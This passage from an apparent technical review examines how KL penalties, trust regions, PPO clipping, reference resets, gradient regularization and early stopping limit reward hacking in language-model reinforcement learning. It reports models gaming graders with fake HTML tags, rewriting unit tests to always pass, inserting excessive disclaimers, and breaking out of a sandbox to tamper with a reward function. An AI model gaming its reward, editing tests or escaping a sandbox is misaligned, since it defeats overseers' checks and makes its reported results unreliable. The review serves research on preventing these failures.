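Most of the KL penalties described so far measure distance from a fixed starting model, while trust regions measure it from the policy just before each update. Some other methods keep the penalty but replace its reference during training, and others stop training early.

### What a trust region guarantees

Researchers developed trust regions to make reinforcement learning more stable, not to guard against flawed rewards. An optimizer uses data from the old policy to predict how a change to the policy would affect return, and larger changes make the prediction less reliable. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) derives a bound on this error.

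The advantage A(s, a) is the return the old policy can expect after taking action a in state s, minus the return it can expect from that state on average. The new policy's return is then

new return = old return + Σ ρ_new(s) · π_new(a | s) · A(s, a)

where ρ_new(s) is the discounted number of times the new policy visits state s. (Return here means the discounted total, not the per-step average.) The optimizer doesn't know ρ_new before it runs the new policy, so it uses the old policy's visits instead, which gives a predicted return. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the error:

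new return ≥ predicted return − ( 4εγ / (1 − γ)² ) · α²

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. Since total variation squared never exceeds KL, the largest KL in any state can replace α².

Suppose each update chooses the policy that maximizes the right side. The old policy is one of the candidates, and for it the right side equals its own return, because its distance from itself is zero. The chosen policy's return must therefore be at least as high, so no update lowers the return.

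Steps that satisfy this bound are tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a total reward between 0 and 1 per run, the constant can be as large as 39,600, so a KL of 0.000025 nats in one state can subtract the whole reward range. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit on KL, averaged over states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that an update within such a limit can still lower return, by at most an amount that depends on the limit.

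All these results concern return under the reward the optimizer receives. If that reward is a proxy, the theorem guarantees that the proxy return never falls. A similar guarantee for the true reward would require the true advantages, which the designer doesn't have. A trust region limits how much true reward a single update can lose, but the losses can add up over many updates.

### How far small steps can go

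In the three-response example, suppose each update maximizes the proxy reward within 0.001 nats of the previous policy. Each update then multiplies every response's probability by exp(c · proxy), for some constant c, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Multiplying several such factors gives another factor of the same form, so the updates follow exactly the same path of policies as gradually weakening a KL penalty.

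| Updates | Exploit | KL from the original reference | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.48 |
| 17 | 7% | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 31 | 24% | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 45 | 53% | 2.03 | −0.06 |

The limits on the 45 steps add up to 0.045 nats, but the policy ends 2.03 nats from where it started. KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so 45 steps in the same direction produce about 45² times the KL of one step. Gao and colleagues saw the same quadratic growth in their unpenalized runs. A limit on each update therefore slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

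### Clipping in PPO

Language-model developers mostly use a simpler method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), or variants of it such as GRPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define r as an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each sampled action contributes

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

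to the objective, where A is the estimated advantage, ε is now the clipping width, often 0.2, and clip keeps r between the two limits. Once a favored action has become 20 percent more likely, making it even more likely earns nothing further.

Clipping removes the incentive to move further but doesn't prevent it. All actions depend on the same network weights, so an update that favors one token can push another past its limit. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that removing such tokens from the training objective also leaves the distance between the two policies unchanged.

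After each round of updates, the current policy becomes the old policy, and the next round's limits are relative to it. An action that becomes 1.2 times as likely each round can go from one in a million to near certainty in 76 rounds.

Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. These experiments used the same reward for training and evaluation, so they show that clipping helps an optimizer raise its reward. If that reward is a flawed proxy, a better optimizer may exploit the flaw sooner.

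Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, criticize clipping for treating rare and common tokens differently. With ε = 0.2, clipping allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because the ratio is about 0.81, even though this moves 0.19 of probability. But clipping applies when a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, because the ratio is 100, even though this moves only about 0.01. They propose limiting an estimate of total variation or KL instead, and report faster and more stable training.

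Clipping at 1.2 would spread the rare token's rise over about 26 rounds, while a limit on total variation could allow it in one. Qi and colleagues want to allow faster rises because rare tokens help a model explore new ways of reasoning, but this could also let a rare reward-hacking exploit spread faster.

### Resetting the reference

Reference resets combine a KL penalty with a moving reference. The designer trains with a penalty for a while, makes the current policy the new reference, and continues. If each round reaches its ideal optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by exp( proxy(y) / β ) and rescales. After k rounds,

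πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( k · proxy(y) / β )

which is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/k. In the example, four rounds at β = 1 end at the policy for β = 0.25.

| Rounds at β = 1 | Equivalent single β | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
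| 3 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 2.01 | −0.05 |

A designer who monitored only the distance from the current reference would see almost the same number in every round, while the true reward collapsed.

In experiments, however, resets have done better than this calculation implies. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The table shows how often it preferred each model's summaries to reference summaries.

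| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Further experiments tested whether a weaker penalty could explain the improvement. For the smaller Pythia model, five rounds at β = 0.3, with a reset every 200 steps, should have the same optimum as a single run at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two setups had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the fixed weights tested, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β in steps, to β/2, β/3 and so on, worked better than a fixed weight but not as well as resets.

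The calculation describes only where ideal training would end, so differences like these must come from how the optimizer gets there. Ackermann and colleagues attribute them to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the proxy reward. After each reset, the gradient first grew and the proxy reward rose quickly. The reward then leveled off, but the gradient kept shrinking with further training. The optimum became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so the next round started with a more accurate proxy.

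These results show that two training methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce very different true rewards. But they don't establish that a designer can keep resetting the reference safely, because resets put no lasting limit on how far the policy can move from the original reference.

### Penalizing the size of the gradient

The argument for flat optima rests on pairs of similar responses. If the proxy scores two nearly identical responses very differently, but their true rewards are close, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose similar responses differ by at most d in true reward, and the policy produces pairs of similar responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than K with probability P. Ackermann and colleagues prove that for K > d,

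excess error ≥ 2 · ( σ(K) − σ(d) )² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the excess error measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. They also show, for a simplified policy with continuous actions and normally distributed noise, that flatter optima make such pairs less likely.

This is a lower bound on the error, so sharp differences in score imply mistakes, but a flat region can also contain them. If a reward model overrates every flattering answer by the same amount, the proxy can be flat and wrong. The researchers acknowledge that favoring flat optima could even cause reward hacking in such a case.

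Gradient regularization aims for flat optima directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the proxy reward's gradient from the training objective. At each update, it moves the weights slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer toward weights where the gradient is smaller. It needs no reference policy. In one set of math runs, it lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses already took 7.4 seconds.

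They compared it with KL penalties on instruction following and grade-school math. For instruction following, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results against reference answers. For math, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored each answer. The table shows win rates for instruction following and actual accuracy for math.

| Training | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Math, 0.5B | Math, 1.5B |
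|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the math judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, and gradient regularization did better. Neither method's strength was tuned for the math tasks, so a better-chosen KL weight might have narrowed the gap between them.

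When a program checked the final answers instead, the smaller model reached 44.2 percent with a KL penalty, 52.1 percent with no penalty and 56.2 percent with gradient regularization. The KL penalty held back useful learning here, as it did in several experiments in the previous section.

Gradient regularization did not always perform best. The researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment twice, with newly trained starting and reward models. With the most accurate reward model, resets reached a win rate of 42.4 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for gradient regularization and 38.5 percent for a KL penalty.

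### When to stop along a path

Early stopping needs no penalty or reference model during training, but the designer must decide when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of occupancy measures, which form a solid with flat faces. They study steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. It follows a straight line until it reaches a face, then continues along that face.

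Suppose a model chooses between a poor answer, a good answer and a flashy one, starting with equal probabilities. The answers' true rewards are 0, 3 and 2, and their proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3.

| Point on the path | Poor | Good | Flashy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Turn | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

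At first, good and flashy answers replace poor ones, so the proxy and true rewards both rise. Once no poor answers remain, the proxy reward can rise only if flashy answers replace good ones, which lowers the true reward.

The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ, below 90 degrees, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

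proxy gain per unit of distance < |p| · sin θ

where p is the part of the proxy reward vector that lies along the directions in which occupancy measures can move. Everything in this condition except θ is measurable without the true reward. In the example, the two rewards are 38 degrees apart, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.16 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.71 after it, so a designer who knew the angle would stop at the turn. If the designer knew instead that the angle was below 19 degrees, continuing would be safe.

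The proxy gain per unit of distance never rises along a steepest-ascent path, so stopping where it first drops below the threshold gives the highest worst-case true return of any point on that path.

In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of cases without the early-stopping rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. In most cases true reward did not fall even without the rule, so any reward lost by stopping early brought no benefit. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

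The researchers had built both rewards, so they knew the exact angle between them. If a designer's bound on that angle is too low, the rule may stop training too late or not at all. The rule also needs occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

In the example with the plain, good and exploit responses, the two rewards are 120 degrees apart, so no first step is safe by this rule. Steepest ascent would lower the true reward immediately. The KL-penalized path raises the true reward at first because it favors responses that the reference already gives often.

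### Signals for stopping

A designer without a bound on the angle has to measure the true reward or find a quantity that changes with it. Measuring it takes many samples. If about half of the responses are good, estimating the difference in the share of good responses between two checkpoints to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 770 judged responses from each.

True reward can also drop too quickly for occasional checks to catch. Suppose an exploit starts as one in a million responses and scores one point higher on the proxy than every other response. On the KL-penalized path, it makes up only 1 percent of responses when 1/β is 9.2, but half of them when 1/β reaches 13.8.

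In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found sudden drops in true reward when they compared networks of different sizes. They tested nine flawed proxies in traffic, pandemic, glucose and video-game simulations. More capable agents earned less true reward with five of the proxies, and with four of those the drop was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp.

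These comparisons suggest that a stopping point chosen with a small model may be wrong for a larger one, but they don't show how suddenly true reward falls within a single training run. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will miss some cases of reward hacking. They propose training detectors to recognize when a policy behaves abnormally compared with a trusted one.

The size of the gradient is another signal, and monitoring it takes almost no extra compute because the optimizer already calculates the gradient. In the math experiment with a language-model judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw it rise as the unregularized model began to hack the judge. But the gradient could stay small while a policy exploits a broad, flat error in the proxy.

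In practice, a recognizable pattern of unwanted behavior may be the clearest sign of reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Claude Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

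The company resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments to keep it from learning them again. Without that change, the model would probably have relearned them. A rollback is early stopping applied after the fact, so it also requires a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

Anthropic also describes what can happen when hacking continues. It trained a model on 80 environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

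By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments still stayed in training longer than they should have, because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

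## What the reference policy itself has to provide

Staying close to a reference policy, like rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, helps only if that policy or checkpoint is sound. Every guarantee so far compares the trained policy with the reference, so a policy that is provably almost as good as the reference may still be bad if the reference is bad.

### When the reference has already learned to cheat

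In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit two Python files, one for its solution and one that tests the solution. It earns the proxy reward if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, requires a correct expression for the original numbers and target. A model can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

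The researchers first trained eight models on this task with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated, and about 1.2 percent of the examples contained such cheating. The researchers had kept only examples that passed the test, a common filter that removes honest failures but keeps successful cheating. As a result, neither the reference nor the proxy guards against cheating that passes the test.

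The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. In two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the rate peaked at 80 to 90 percent. Correct solutions became rarer as cheating spread, which would not happen on the ideal KL-penalized path with this kind of test. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. But one of those two, Llama 3.2 3B, reached about 80 percent when the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, 5 percent of which contained cheating.

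Two further results suggest that the examples caused the cheating. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of the conditions they compared. The contaminated version of that model also cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target.

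Khalifa and colleagues list no KL penalty among their training settings, so their runs don't test how well one would have worked. Preventing cheating with a penalty becomes much harder once fine-tuning has made the reference policy more likely to cheat. By a rough calculation, if fine-tuning raises the probability of cheating from one in a billion to 1.2 percent, reaching a 90 percent cheating rate takes a KL of 3.7 nats instead of 18.3. Cheating also appears in the samples much sooner. If each step samples eight responses to each of 32 problems, a model that cheats 1.2 percent of the time produces about three cheating responses per step. At one in a billion, a run of more than 100,000 responses would probably contain none. Once cheating appears, hack bias can speed up its growth.

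*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with cheating in 10 percent of the demonstrations. Its method adds a reward from a discriminator trained to tell the model's responses from the demonstrations. The resulting model was almost as accurate as one trained on the true reward, and it cheated very little. The suggested explanation is that once the model cheats more often than the demonstrations do, cheating becomes a sign that a response came from the model, so the discriminator gives cheating responses a lower reward. If so, the method limits how common cheating becomes, but there is no reason to expect it to eliminate cheating.

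### When the reference is only an imitation

Before reinforcement learning, a language model is trained to imitate people by predicting what they write. This training penalizes the model heavily for giving a low probability to something people write, and much less for giving a small probability to something they would never write.

Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes a backup, but a model that imitates the engineer does so once in 1,000 opportunities. The KL divergence of the engineer's policy from the imitator's is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the engineer. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to show that when two of these divergences are small, the third can still be large.

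The paper's main theorem shows that the gap can matter even for an ideal imitator, one that considers every computer program that might describe the trusted person's behavior. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, and its weight then rises or falls depending on how well it predicts what the person does.

Take any program that predicts the person well. A longer version could behave identically until some event that has never happened before, then switch to maximizing the reward. Both versions have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the switching versions keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. After the event, a policy can therefore follow the reward-maximizing plan at a cost of at most

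KL ≤ Δ · log 2

nats in total, however long it continues. A switch that takes 20 bits to describe would cost at most 14 nats. The description has to cover the reward function, the event, a procedure for finding high-reward actions and a number that sets how much reward to aim for.

The bound doesn't depend on how carefully the trusted person behaves. More data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly. A limit on total variation would be worse, because the optimized policy would raise the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, even if the reference were the trusted person's own policy.

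Nobody can run this ideal imitator, and a realistic description might be long. A 1,000-bit description would give a bound of 693 nats, so the theorem is more reason to worry about loose limits than tight ones. It matters mainly when very high reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward signal.

The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The original Mixtral model wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference. They built the KL limit into the policy, so that its divergence from the reference could not exceed a fixed budget over a 256-token conversation.

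With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget, but after that the reference model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost no more of it. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 still rated the original model's teacher better than the 10-nat version in 85 percent of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat version in 89 percent.

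A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, although the KL per token was lower. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can adopt simple, unhuman patterns while staying at a small KL divergence from an imitator, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are usually simple.

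Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. If one plausible model gives zero probability to the engineer deleting a backup, the imitator never deletes one. When its probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that it asks for help. If the plausible models include the correct one, any policy within a given KL of this imitator is within the same KL of the trusted person. But there is no practical way yet to build such an imitator for language models, and an agent that relied on it would sometimes have to wait for a person.

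### When the reward model is accurate only on its training data

Developers often keep a policy near the reference because they expect the reward model to be accurate there. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error on the training data guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow a large loss of true reward. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalizes distance from a reference.

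Suppose every ordinary response gets 0 from both the proxy and the true reward, while an exploit gets 1 from the proxy and −1 from the true reward. If the reference produces the exploit with probability 1 in 10,000, the proxy's average error on the reference's responses is only 0.0002. But with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus the penalty produces the exploit 69 percent of the time. For that rate to stay below 1 percent at this β, the reference would have to produce the exploit with probability below about 1 in 2.2 million.

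The coverage bound behind chi-squared preference optimization, ε√(1 + χ²), allows an error this large. In the example, ε is 0.02 and the square root is about 69, so the bound is 1.38, which is also the actual gap between the two rewards.

A change in prompts can raise the limit on the error even if the policy never changes. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) apply the same bound to prompts and responses together. They show that the square root is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. If medical questions make up 1 percent of the labeled prompts but half of those in use, the prompt factor is about 5. For a policy identical to the reference, the limit on the error is then about five times as high as on the training data.

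The responses in the reward model's data may also come from older models or a mixture of several. If a developer fine-tunes a new reference but keeps an old reward model, the KL penalty measures distance from the new reference rather than from the models that produced the reward model's data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) treats the reference and the policy that collected the data as separate. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the optimal policy under the KL penalty, including any action the reference might take in the states the optimal policy visits. A stronger penalty moves the optimal policy toward the reference, but this helps only if the data cover the reference well.

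### When the reference is safe but weak

A KL limit restricts a rare correct answer as much as an equally rare exploit. If the reference solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and produces an exploit once in 100, making the solution certain takes 9.2 nats, while making the exploit certain takes 4.6. Any KL limit loose enough to allow a policy that always produces the solution therefore also allows one that always uses the exploit.

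How much a KL penalty reduces the gains from training depends on what the reference can already do. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested KL weights of 0.001 and 0.01 on math and coding. On coding, the starting model could already solve a large share of the problems given enough attempts, and the stronger penalty preserved the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts. On math, where the starting model had more left to learn, both weights reduced the gains. Training on the model's own earlier successes preserved newly learned abilities better, since a penalty toward a fixed reference can only preserve abilities the reference already has.

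A KL penalty also does not fully preserve the reference's good behaviors. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual penalty discourages responses the reference would rarely give, but not the loss of responses it often gives. If a reference warns users about risks in 10 percent of its responses, a policy can drop all of those responses while adding only 0.105 nats to the KL divergence. In a stress test with β = 1, training was stable only because the policy could hardly change, which also kept it from improving much.

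Even a capable reference and a perfect reward don't guarantee quick progress. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a task in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Under ordinary gradient training, the average reward rises steadily, but the best response becomes exponentially rare and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal final policy is too weak to prevent this. Regularly resetting the reference does prevent it in their analysis, because each round can use a strong penalty. With a flawed proxy, though, resets also remove the lasting limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model.

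*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that penalizing distance from a reference policy works only if the reference already performs well. If it performs poorly, a strong penalty keeps the new policy weak, while a light one lets it exploit the proxy reward. The paper proposes correcting the proxy instead. After a policy is trained on the proxy, people compare its runs with the reference's, and a network learns a correction to the reward from their choices. Training then starts again with the corrected reward.

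The researchers tested this in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-garden environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The traffic and glucose references imitated only a few demonstrations. In all four environments, policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference. They also beat policies trained on the original proxy with an occupancy penalty, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best version of that penalty.

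This comparison also favors repair because repair receives new information about the true reward. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, which the researchers simulated from the true reward instead of asking people. The results still show that a poor reference can be useful. Repair worked about as well with a randomly initialized policy as the reference, since the reference only had to provide a contrast with the exploit. In the tomato garden, however, repair did not reach near-optimal performance when the proxy itself was random.

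*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also changes the reward instead of adding a KL penalty. Its method minimizes the largest regret a policy could have under any reward in a range close to the proxy. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. The method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. A more pessimistic method that maximizes the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so too much caution about the proxy can reduce the gold reward more than the hacking it prevents.

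### What to measure about a reference

Before relying on closeness to a reference, a developer would need to measure:

- How often the reference already exploits the proxy, using a check that doesn't share the proxy's flaws. To guarantee that an exploit stays below 10 percent under a 1-nat limit, its reference probability must be below about 1 in 570,000. Confirming that with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.7 million checked responses without a single exploit.
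- How the reference behaves in unfamiliar situations, compared with the people it imitates. Disagreement between several separately trained imitators can reveal where it is guessing, although Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.
- How accurate the reward model is on the reference's own responses to the prompts it will meet in use. The largest errors matter as well as the average, because training can make a rare response common.
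- How often the reference gives a good response to each kind of prompt, and whether good responses are more common than exploits.
- The reference's average true reward, since a guarantee of doing no worse than the reference is worth only as much as the reference itself.
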